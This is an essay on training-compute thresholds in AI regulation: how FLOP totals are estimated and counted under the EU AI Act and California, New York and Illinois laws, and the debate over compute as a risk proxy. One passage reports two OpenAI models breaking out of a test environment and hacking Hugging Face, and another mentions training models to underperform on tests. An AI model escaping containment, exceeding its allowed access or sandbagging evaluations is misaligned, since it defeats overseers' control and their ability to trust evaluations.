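# Training compute as a proxy for AI risk: what it shows regulators and what it hides

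## Training compute and the laws that count it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used that total to decide which models and companies need special oversight. Developers whose models pass a set amount, called a compute threshold, take on legal duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents, that mostly don't apply below it. Lawmakers are concerned about large harms: help with building a biological weapon, a cyberattack that no human supervises, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Regulators cannot measure these dangers directly, so they use the number of operations as a proxy, which may miss some risks.

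Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, raised that worry in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million. His veto message warned of "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. The message is quoted in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has lighter duties and the same 10^26 threshold. The legislature repeated the objection in the law's findings, writing that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA, a database of AI laws, 2025).

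### What the number measures

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large or small values. It is easily confused with FLOPS or FLOP/s, which engineers use for the speed of a chip. Even CSIS expands the term as operations "per second". The legal thresholds for models are total numbers of operations. Running at full speed, a computing cluster that can perform 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach a total of 10^26.

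Training uses those operations to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage. The model produces a probability for each possible next token across trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Post-training covers all later training of the same model, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The parameters stay fixed after training ends. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task.

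For pre-training there is a simple estimate of the total:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Two come from processing the token, when the computer multiplies each active parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum. About four more come from working out how each parameter contributed to the error, because the computer must trace the error back to both the parameters and the intermediate values they acted on. The formula leaves out some arithmetic, chiefly the step in which the model compares tokens with one another, but the omission is small for ordinary training runs.

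DeepSeek-V3 makes a good worked example, because the Chinese company DeepSeek published both inputs when it released the model in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it uses a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the network. About 37 billion parameters are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

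6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the European threshold of 10^25 and a thirtieth of California's 10^26. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is eighteen times higher and well over the European threshold. The estimate covers only pre-training. This hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek reports that post-training took about 5,000 of the 2.8 million hours of chip time. It could matter a great deal for a model with a long reinforcement-learning stage, so whether such a model crosses a threshold may depend on what the rules require its developer to count.

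Inference takes about 2N operations per token, because the model's parameters aren't adjusted. A thousand-token answer from DeepSeek-V3 therefore takes roughly 7 × 10^13 FLOP, and pre-training the model took as many operations as about 44 billion such answers. None of the legal totals include the operations used to answer users, even when a user pays for more of them to get a better result.

### From operations to ability

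The case for treating total training compute as informative rests on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers train them with more compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose. In their fit, ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11 percent, provided that the developer split the extra compute sensibly between a larger model and more data. The curve was regular enough for a developer to forecast the loss of a large run from a series of small ones. Models with lower loss also tend to do better at tasks such as exams, programming and translation.

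Models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ in ability. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind compared two of the company's models. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, for an estimated 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens, for an estimated 5.9 × 10^23. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, a gap too large for the small difference in compute to explain. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so a forecast of it gives little information about any single skill. The skills that worry legislators, such as planning a cyberattack or troubleshooting work with a pathogen, make up a very small part of that average.

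### The thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023. According to CSIS, most state bills still use it as their reference point, and it also served as a benchmark for the EU negotiators who were then working on the AI Act's chapter about advanced models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and a June 2026 federal order on access to models before release set up only a voluntary scheme. The EU and three states now set the binding thresholds.

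| Law | Compute line | Status in December 2026 | What crossing the line triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | No longer in force since January 2025 | Developers had to report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 | A rebuttable presumption that puts the model in the "systemic risk" class. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity |
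| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since 1 January 2026 | All frontier developers: a transparency report at release, and incident reports within 15 days. Above $500 million in annual revenue: also a published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments and regular reports on internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Enacted and amended; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours. Above $500 million: also a disclosure statement and a share of the oversight office's costs |
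| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 operations | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours. Above $500 million: also a disclosure statement from 2027 and a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is the lowest in force for general-purpose models. A provider whose model exceeds it can argue to the European Commission that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the stricter class, on grounds such as its test results or number of users. Guidelines that the Commission issued in 2025 set a separate figure of 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model counts as general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models have basic duties on documentation and copyright.

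White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and gave businesses more time to comply with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, a different category from general-purpose models. The main changes listed in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, are new deadlines, a clearer division of powers among supervisors, and added mechanisms for legal clarity and implementation, and they do not include a new compute threshold.

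American state laws use training compute to determine which companies they cover, and revenue to determine which of those companies have heavier duties. California's SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties apply if the developer, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Summaries often blur these two thresholds. CSIS, for example, describes SB 53 as covering only companies above the revenue threshold, but the statute puts some duties on every frontier developer. CSIS also gives Illinois a 15-day reporting period, but the Illinois statute sets 72 hours.

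New York adopted the same two-part test by amending its RAISE Act, which had originally also used compute to define a large developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been. A company can be fined up to $1 million the first time it breaks the law and up to $3 million each time after that. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex (2026). The penalty clause in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up that trained a model above 10^26 operations would have to report incidents to New York, but could not be fined under that clause for failing to do so.

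California's penalties go up to $1 million per violation (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). Illinois uses New York's penalty scale, and only its attorney general can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to require an audit by an independent third party. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The audit tests whether a company has complied with the Act, and only a company that has already crossed both thresholds has to commission one.

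The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers about six times as many models as the American threshold of 10^26, based on a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the list had three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. It includes only models whose compute Epoch could estimate, so the true numbers may well be higher for both thresholds.

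The three state laws also apply only to a "foundation model", defined as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Biden's order set a separate and much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, but none of the three states kept it. A specialized model for designing proteins or viruses would probably fall outside all three laws no matter how much compute went into it, because it would not be trained on a broad data set. Newsom described a similar case in the veto message.

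In ordinary use, "frontier model" means one of the most capable models of its time. The state laws define it as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a model can meet one definition but not the other. DeepSeek reported results for V3 that were comparable to those of the leading closed models of late 2024, which made it a frontier model in the ordinary sense. But its training used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 3% of the threshold in California's law.

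Which companies these laws should cover is still unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists this question among the decisions California faces as it implements SB 53. Eight days after the report appeared, Newsom's office published recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing both during and after training. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also proposes giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown. These proposals have not changed the law, which still uses the 10^26 threshold.

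### What the proxy depends on

Regulators chose compute largely because it is one of the few facts about a model that a developer can estimate before training starts. But they can use it to find dangerous models only if several conditions all hold.

These laws depend on an accurate count of operations. The DeepSeek example shows that one wrong input can move a model across a legal threshold, and the developer usually holds the records needed to check the count. The American state laws include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, which is sensible but gives the developer more to track and outsiders more to verify.

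The number of operations also has to track capability if training compute is to serve as a proxy for risk. Scaling laws support this link for models of the same generation built in similar ways. The support is weaker when developers find better methods, as they did with Chinchilla, or when a model gains ability from something not counted in the training total, such as extra computing when the model is used.

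Using compute as a proxy for risk also assumes that capability tracks harm. The state laws define catastrophic risk as a material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. Whether a capable model contributes to such an incident depends on who can use it, what safeguards surround it and what systems it can reach. The reporting rules can also leave gaps. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that this triggered no disclosure rule.

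The people who administer the threshold have to keep checking for risks it misses. SB 53 partly provides for this by requiring the California Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. But for "frontier model", the department is instructed to keep the term fitted to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". It could follow that instruction by recommending a higher threshold as training runs grow, without ever asking whether a model well below the threshold had become dangerous.

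## Why regulators chose training compute

Researchers were counting training operations for years before any legislature took an interest, because they wanted to explain why AI was improving so quickly and estimate how long the spending behind it could last. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Later estimates, which covered more models, gave a slower rate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) summarizes them as a doubling about every two years before 2010 and roughly every six months afterwards. At the six-month rate, the largest runs grow tenfold in about twenty months.

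Much of the early debate was about when this growth would stop. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes a 2018 analysis that estimated the trend would last another 3.5 to 10 years, and a 2022 repeat with fuller data that put the end between 2030 and 2040. Both analyses studied cost and supply, and neither estimated how much compute would make a model dangerous.

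### How the two figures spread

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the government might license and test powerful models. According to The Washington Times (2023), he said lawmakers could base the threshold on computing power, but he would prefer one based on capabilities. A capability threshold is hard to apply before training, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

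Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a long proposal for governing the most capable models, suggested in an appendix that regulators could treat any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute as potentially dangerous, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". The proposal made no definite recommendation, and its authors did not think any broadly capable model of the time was dangerous enough to meet their own definition. They had evidence that capability rises with compute but offered none that danger starts at 10^26 FLOP.

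President Biden's executive order used the same figure that October, but this doesn't prove that the White House took it from the paper. A letter openly hostile to the order, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), alleged that the research organisation RAND had "an outsized role" in drafting the relevant section. A RAND spokesperson described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. The order treated the figure as provisional, telling the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and keep updating them. By July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26, so the threshold was aimed at the next generation of models.

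When EU negotiators agreed the AI Act in December 2023, they set the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US figure. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) quotes the European Commission's reason from a public question-and-answer page, which said that the capabilities of models above the threshold were "not yet well enough understood" and could pose systemic risks. Cohere, which develops language models, explains that the threshold approximated the compute used to train the most advanced models at the time. Heim and Koessler's count is consistent with this. By mid-2024, one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had an officially reported total above 10^25, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above it too. The EU threshold was therefore at the existing frontier, about twenty months of compute growth below the US one.

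In money, the gap was large. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked out the price of each threshold. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed an Nvidia H100 chip that performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second and spends 40 percent of that capacity on useful work:

2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 2.9 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour

10^26 ÷ (2.9 × 10^18) ≈ 35 million chip-hours

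At $2 an hour, that comes to $69 million, and Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, making $104 million. Reaching the European threshold would cost about $10 million. Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than the law's drafters expected, because many firms could spend $10 million on a training run but very few could spend $100 million.

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in California in February 2024, kept the 10^26 threshold and added the $100 million cost test. A model had to meet both to be covered. By Clark's arithmetic, the two tests picked out nearly the same models that year, but they would have diverged as chips got cheaper. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if 10^26 was the size of model needed to cure cancer. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* quotes a letter Wiener wrote to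 Horowitz's firm defending the figure. He argued that the threshold exempted models that, on the evidence so far, "lack the ability to cause critical harm", because testers had already checked the publicly released models for highly hazardous capabilities.

Wiener's argument is the best reason anyone gave for the 10^26 threshold, but it held only for a while. It relied on tests of the models that were public in the summer of 2024. DeepSeek-V3, a frontier model in the ordinary sense despite its small training run, came out that December. Those tests could not have covered it or the stronger low-compute models that followed.

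The 10^26 figure outlasted both the bill and the executive order. It appeared in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules, and then in SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws modelled on it. By July 2025, two years after the figure was an example in an appendix, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described it as having "emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny". Hooker (2024) had already objected, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, that no policy using 10^25 or 10^26 explained why the number should not be higher or lower. The Commission and Wiener gave explanations outside the legal texts, but these concerned the compute used by models that existed in 2023 and 2024 and did not identify an amount at which a model becomes dangerous.

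### The case for counting operations

Training compute can be a reasonable thing to measure even when the threshold set for it is poorly justified. Heim and Koessler, who wrote their paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, make the fullest case for this. They list six useful properties of training compute. Only one, that compute tracks risk, is directly about danger. Three others help regulators run the system cheaply and fairly, because compute is easy to count, outsiders can check it, and a threshold spares small developers. The last two, that compute is known early and that the measure is hard to evade, are partly about danger and partly about administration, because they affect whether a rule reaches the right models in time.

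The argument for using compute as a proxy for risk is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier. People can misuse a more capable model for worse things, and more people will rely on it. Heim and Koessler admit that neither correlation is perfect and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Hooker thinks even that is generous, and points to small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, for instance, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

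The difference between the two models is less dramatic in training compute than in parameters. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion, so the formula 6ND gives roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama. The better model, Llama, used about a fifth as much compute. The proxy still failed here, but both models were well under 10^25 FLOP, and the example doesn't show a low-compute model outperforming the most advanced ones. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after the SB 1047 veto, argued that the most capable language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. If that holds, a threshold can catch new dangers where they first appear, even though compute ranks the models below the threshold poorly.

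Counting operations takes less work than testing a model for dangerous skills. A developer can calculate the total from the model's design and the amount of data, or from chip records. But the ease of counting depends on agreement about what to include, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no standard method exists. They would count only pre-training, while a recital of the AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

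I think the strongest argument for using training compute is that developers plan large runs carefully and can estimate the compute before they begin, whereas forecasts of capability remain unreliable. A regulator can therefore require a company to have protections against theft of a model's parameters in place before training starts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) adds that a state can hardly impose rules on the handling of training data if developers discover only after release that the rules applied to them. The usefulness of an early estimate depends on when the duties begin. Biden's order covered planned training runs, and the EU requires notice once a provider knows that a model will cross the threshold, but California's transparency report is due only when the model is released.

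Outsiders could check how much compute a developer used, but this is not yet common practice. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without learning how the customer's model works. That helps less when the developer owns the data centre. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule as a warning, because it let companies decide whether they were covered and many concluded that they were not.

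Compute thresholds are also harder to evade than capability tests. A developer can train its model to do badly on a test, but with a given design and training method, using less compute means a weaker model. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter essay, replies that developers are always trying to use less compute anyway. Compute is an expense that companies want to cut, whereas banks, which American law regulates by size, generally want to grow. Heim and Koessler regard better methods as natural progress rather than circumvention. That distinction matters if a regulator wants to assign blame, but it doesn't improve safety, because an equally capable model ends up below the threshold either way.

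The last property, sparing small developers, follows from the high cost of large training runs. Heim and Koessler put the cost of the final run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, before staff and experiments. *Frontier AI Regulation* had already listed as an advantage that companies able to afford so much compute could also afford to comply. But this protection weakens as computation gets cheaper. The amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years for AI chips, so a $70 million run in 2024 would cost about $35 million in 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Sparing small companies also means sparing any that build something dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek to show how influential a small organisation's model can be.

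### A first filter

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as an "initial filter", not as a measure of risk. They argue that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and final the duty attached to it should be. A company whose model crosses the threshold should notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. The test results should then determine which safeguards are needed, and the company should be able to drop any precaution that proves unnecessary. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant passes a set level and only then carries out a full risk assessment.

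Others have defended the same arrangement on grounds of cost. Transformer points out that without an initial filter, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which would hurt start-ups most. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that for a duty such as registration, a badly placed threshold does little harm, since at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

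These arguments address harmless models above the threshold much better than dangerous models below it. Careful testing at the next stage can clear a harmless model that was flagged by mistake, but a dangerous model that was missed never reaches that stage. For missed models, Heim and Koessler rely on the judgment that models below the threshold are "highly unlikely" to pose risks of large-scale harm, and on regulators updating the threshold when that changes.

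Hooker's essay mostly attacks that judgment. Hooker, who then led Cohere's nonprofit research arm, argues that the relation between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that thresholds as implemented are "likely to fail to mitigate risk". Better data and training methods let smaller models do more, and techniques applied after training add abilities that a count of training compute leaves out. Researchers have found that some harms grow with scale, such as toxic output and memorized private data, but these appear far below 10^25 operations and don't justify a threshold there. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one set each year at a percentile of that year's models, and would combine several measures into an index.

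Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of a threshold and misdescribes the laws that use one. Still, both sides agree that compute is a crude proxy, that any threshold will need updating and that regulators should use other measures as well. They disagree about what to do when a model's abilities can't be predicted. Defenders of thresholds think regulators should examine the next large model because nobody knows what it will do, while Hooker thinks this uncertainty means nobody can tell where to set the threshold. Both can be right, since uncertainty is a good reason to examine the largest models but doesn't justify exempting the rest.

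*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) found "a clear lack of consensus" among AI researchers on compute thresholds. Some favour well-designed thresholds, some oppose them altogether, and some would accept them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk. The California Report, which Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047 and Bommasani helped to write, takes the last view. It advises that thresholds such as training compute "should not be used alone", and that compute, if legislators use it at all, may work best as an easy first screen. It also recommends a power to replace the metric itself, since changing the threshold would not help if compute stopped being informative.

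### Whether the laws use it as a filter

A compute threshold used as a filter needs further examination to follow it. Whether a law keeps to Heim and Koessler's design therefore depends on what examination it requires for models above the threshold and whether it can also cover models below it.

The EU comes closest to using compute only to select models for closer scrutiny. Training a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations leads to an evaluation and a risk assessment, and the provider can use the results to contest the classification. Heim and Koessler's one worry was that the Act also attaches a duty to reduce risks directly to the threshold. They hoped the codes of practice would match the safeguards to the test results. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a scientific panel can alert it to models the threshold has missed.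 This second route is weaker because providers below the threshold don't have to carry out the systemic-risk evaluations that would reveal a problem, so the Commission depends on someone else noticing it.

Biden's order also fitted the doctrine, though less fully. It required companies to report the results of their safety tests but didn't require any particular test. For general-purpose models trained with less than 10^26 operations, it had no equivalent of the European designation.

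California kept the threshold but left out most of the examination that was supposed to follow it. The only examination comes from the largest developers' own risk assessments, and no result can release a company from its duties. California also added a revenue test, which follows the advice not to use compute alone, but only literally. Bommasani and colleagues wanted compute paired with something that tracks risk more closely, and they cautioned against generic measures of company size. They did accept that a revenue test makes sense if the aim is to shield start-ups, which is a fair description of California's test.

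The California bills were also weak on updating the threshold. In its comments on the draft California Report, LawAI, a legal research institute, noted that the final SB 1047 largely lacked a way to do this, and warned that future California bills would probably lack one too. SB 53 does better by requiring a yearly review, but the review only produces a recommendation to the legislature. Until the legislature acts, the statute has no procedure for designating a model below the threshold. A developer that has never used more than 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model does not have to report to California under SB 53, even if its own tests show that one of its models could help someone build a biological weapon.

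## What goes into the compute total and who can check it

A developer can arrive at 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations for the same model, depending on what it counts and how it estimates the total. An estimate based on the model's design can differ noticeably from one based on the chips used to train it.

### Two ways to estimate the total

The design-based method uses the formula 6ND, which needs only the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. The hardware-based method uses four other numbers:

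C = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak achieved

Clark's price estimates used this second method. It doesn't require a developer to reveal the model's design or the size of its data set, and it counts every kind of work the chips do. But it can't separate the operations that trained the model from the chips' other work during the same period.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include estimates for several unnamed models. One has a billion parameters and took 370,000 hours of work on Nvidia H100 chips. The Commission assumed a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second and guessed that the chips achieved half of it:

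370,000 × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission gives no token count for this model, but the largest count for any model on its list is 36 trillion. With that many tokens, the other method gives a third as much:

6 × 1 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The two methods would agree if the developer had used about 110 trillion tokens. It is more likely that the chips ran well below half speed, or that they spent some of their time on work the formula leaves out, such as running a second model to help train the first.

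Most gaps between the two methods are smaller. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, found that the methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 estimates. It recommends that developers report both figures and that regulators use their geometric mean, although its annex recommends the harmonic mean.

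The Commission lets providers use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the estimate. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold, without breaking the guidelines. California's SB 53 specifies neither a method nor a margin of error.

### What belongs in the total

The text of SB 53 in AGORA counts compute from the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other material modifications" by the developer. The Commission's general rule is broader and covers all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. Its guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

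| Compute spent on | SB 53 | European Commission | Advice of Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning updates | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Text a model generates for its own reinforcement learning | Not mentioned separately | Counts under the general rule | Counts |
| Synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts unless the data are public | Doesn't count if other models could reuse the data |
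| Failed and experimental runs | Not mentioned | Doesn't count if only people learn from them | Doesn't count |
| Training a teacher model | Not mentioned | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Models merged into one | Not mentioned | All their training counts | Shared training counts once, separate training counts in full |
| Low-precision operations | Count, including integer operations | Count in full | Count in full |

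Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither stage alone reaches California's threshold of 10^26, but SB 53 requires the developer to add them, and the total is 1.1 × 10^26. If the law counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler proposed in 2024, the model would fall below the threshold. SB 53 also covers runs that have only begun, so a developer that planned both stages is covered from the first day of pre-training.

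Part of the 3 × 10^25 operations is used to write the answers that the model then learns from. Writing takes about 2N operations per token and learning takes about 6N. If the model writes four answers of similar length for each one it learns from, writing uses 8N operations for every 6N used in learning. Learning then accounts for only about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and a developer that left out the writing would calculate a total of 9.3 × 10^25, below the threshold. The most natural reading of SB 53 includes the writing, but the statute isn't explicit about this.

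Generating training data can take far more compute than learning from it. Erben and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the game of Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move during training took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from the move took about 10^11.

Synthetic data, training material generated by a model, causes the sharpest disagreement. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission wants it to count the compute for all 100. But if a whole data-generation experiment fails and the developer throws away the results, the Commission doesn't count that compute. Erben and colleagues would leave out any synthetic data that could train other models, because its value doesn't depend on one training run and auditors can't easily tell who generated it or how many samples they rejected. They concede that this conflicts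 with the recital in the AI Act.

Generating training data can take a lot of compute. In a 2025 essay with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimated that generating data for the language model phi-4 with GPT-4o, a separate and stronger model, took compute equal to about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training budget. The Commission's exception for public data gives developers an odd incentive to publish the data they generate, since doing so could lower their compute total.

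Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a usually stronger "teacher", raises a similar problem. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. A company could use 5 × 10^25 operations to train a teacher and 5 × 10^24 to train its student, and the student would stay below the European threshold unless generating the teacher's outputs took another 5 × 10^24. The Commission also leaves out the training of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues defend such exclusions on practical grounds, since nobody knows how to work out what share of a teacher's training ended up in the student.

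Failed runs are easier to justify leaving out. Researchers learn from them what to avoid, much as they do from published papers, and counting them would penalize experimentation. But if a developer restarts from the parameters of an abandoned run, that run's compute counts toward the total under the Commission's rule on reused parameters.

The compute total for a merged model can differ tenfold depending on the counting rule. Erben and colleagues consider ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, that a developer combines into a mixture of experts. They would count only the largest figure, 10^25, because combining models adds less ability than the sum suggests. The Commission would add all ten to get 10^26. Erben and colleagues admit that their rule could let a developer hide compute by attaching many slightly smaller models to a large one.

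Low-precision arithmetic stores each number in fewer bits, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Counting every operation equally makes sense because, according to Erben and colleagues, models trained with the same number of operations at different precisions perform almost equally well. Precision still matters in the hardware method, where using a chip's 8-bit peak speed for a 16-bit run would double the estimate. Erben and colleagues also suggest that for BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with simple additions, the six in 6ND could fall as low as 0.16. That would cut the total for a run from 2 × 10^25 operations to about 5 × 10^23. But they derived the 0.16 from the energy each operation uses, which contradicts their advice to count all operations equally.

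### When another company modifies the model

The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model, from the start of pre-training onwards, as work on the same model, so the compute total grows with each update. But a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold would be about 1.1 × 10^24.

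A modifier that crosses this threshold must document its changes and the data it used. If the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the new version is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in "exceptional circumstances". The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, but much smaller ones can also change a model's abilities.

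The modifier often doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model because the developer keeps the figure secret. If the modifier can't estimate it either, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead of a third of the original model's compute. This substitute is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model in the systemic-risk class and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. If a secret model was trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, a third of its actual compute would be 3.7 × 10^25, eleven times higher than the substitute. A customer can therefore take on legal duties that it would not have had if it had known the original figure.

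The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, took 8 × 10^24 operations to train, and another company trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24 more. The total is now 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But the second company normally wouldn't count as a provider, because it used less than a third of the original amount, and the original developer never crossed the threshold.

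California has a similar gap. SB 53 counts compute from later modifications along with the original run when it defines a frontier model, but it defines a frontier developer by the compute that person "has used, or intends to use". Under a literal reading, a company that adds 2 × 10^25 operations to another firm's 9 × 10^25 may produce a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer. SB 53 lacks a provision from the vetoed SB 1047 that would have addressed part of this problem. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the earlier bill, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model.

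### Who can check the figure

Regulators still rely mostly on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU, US and UK approaches and found that none had an independent technical way to verify a reported total or detect an unreported training run.

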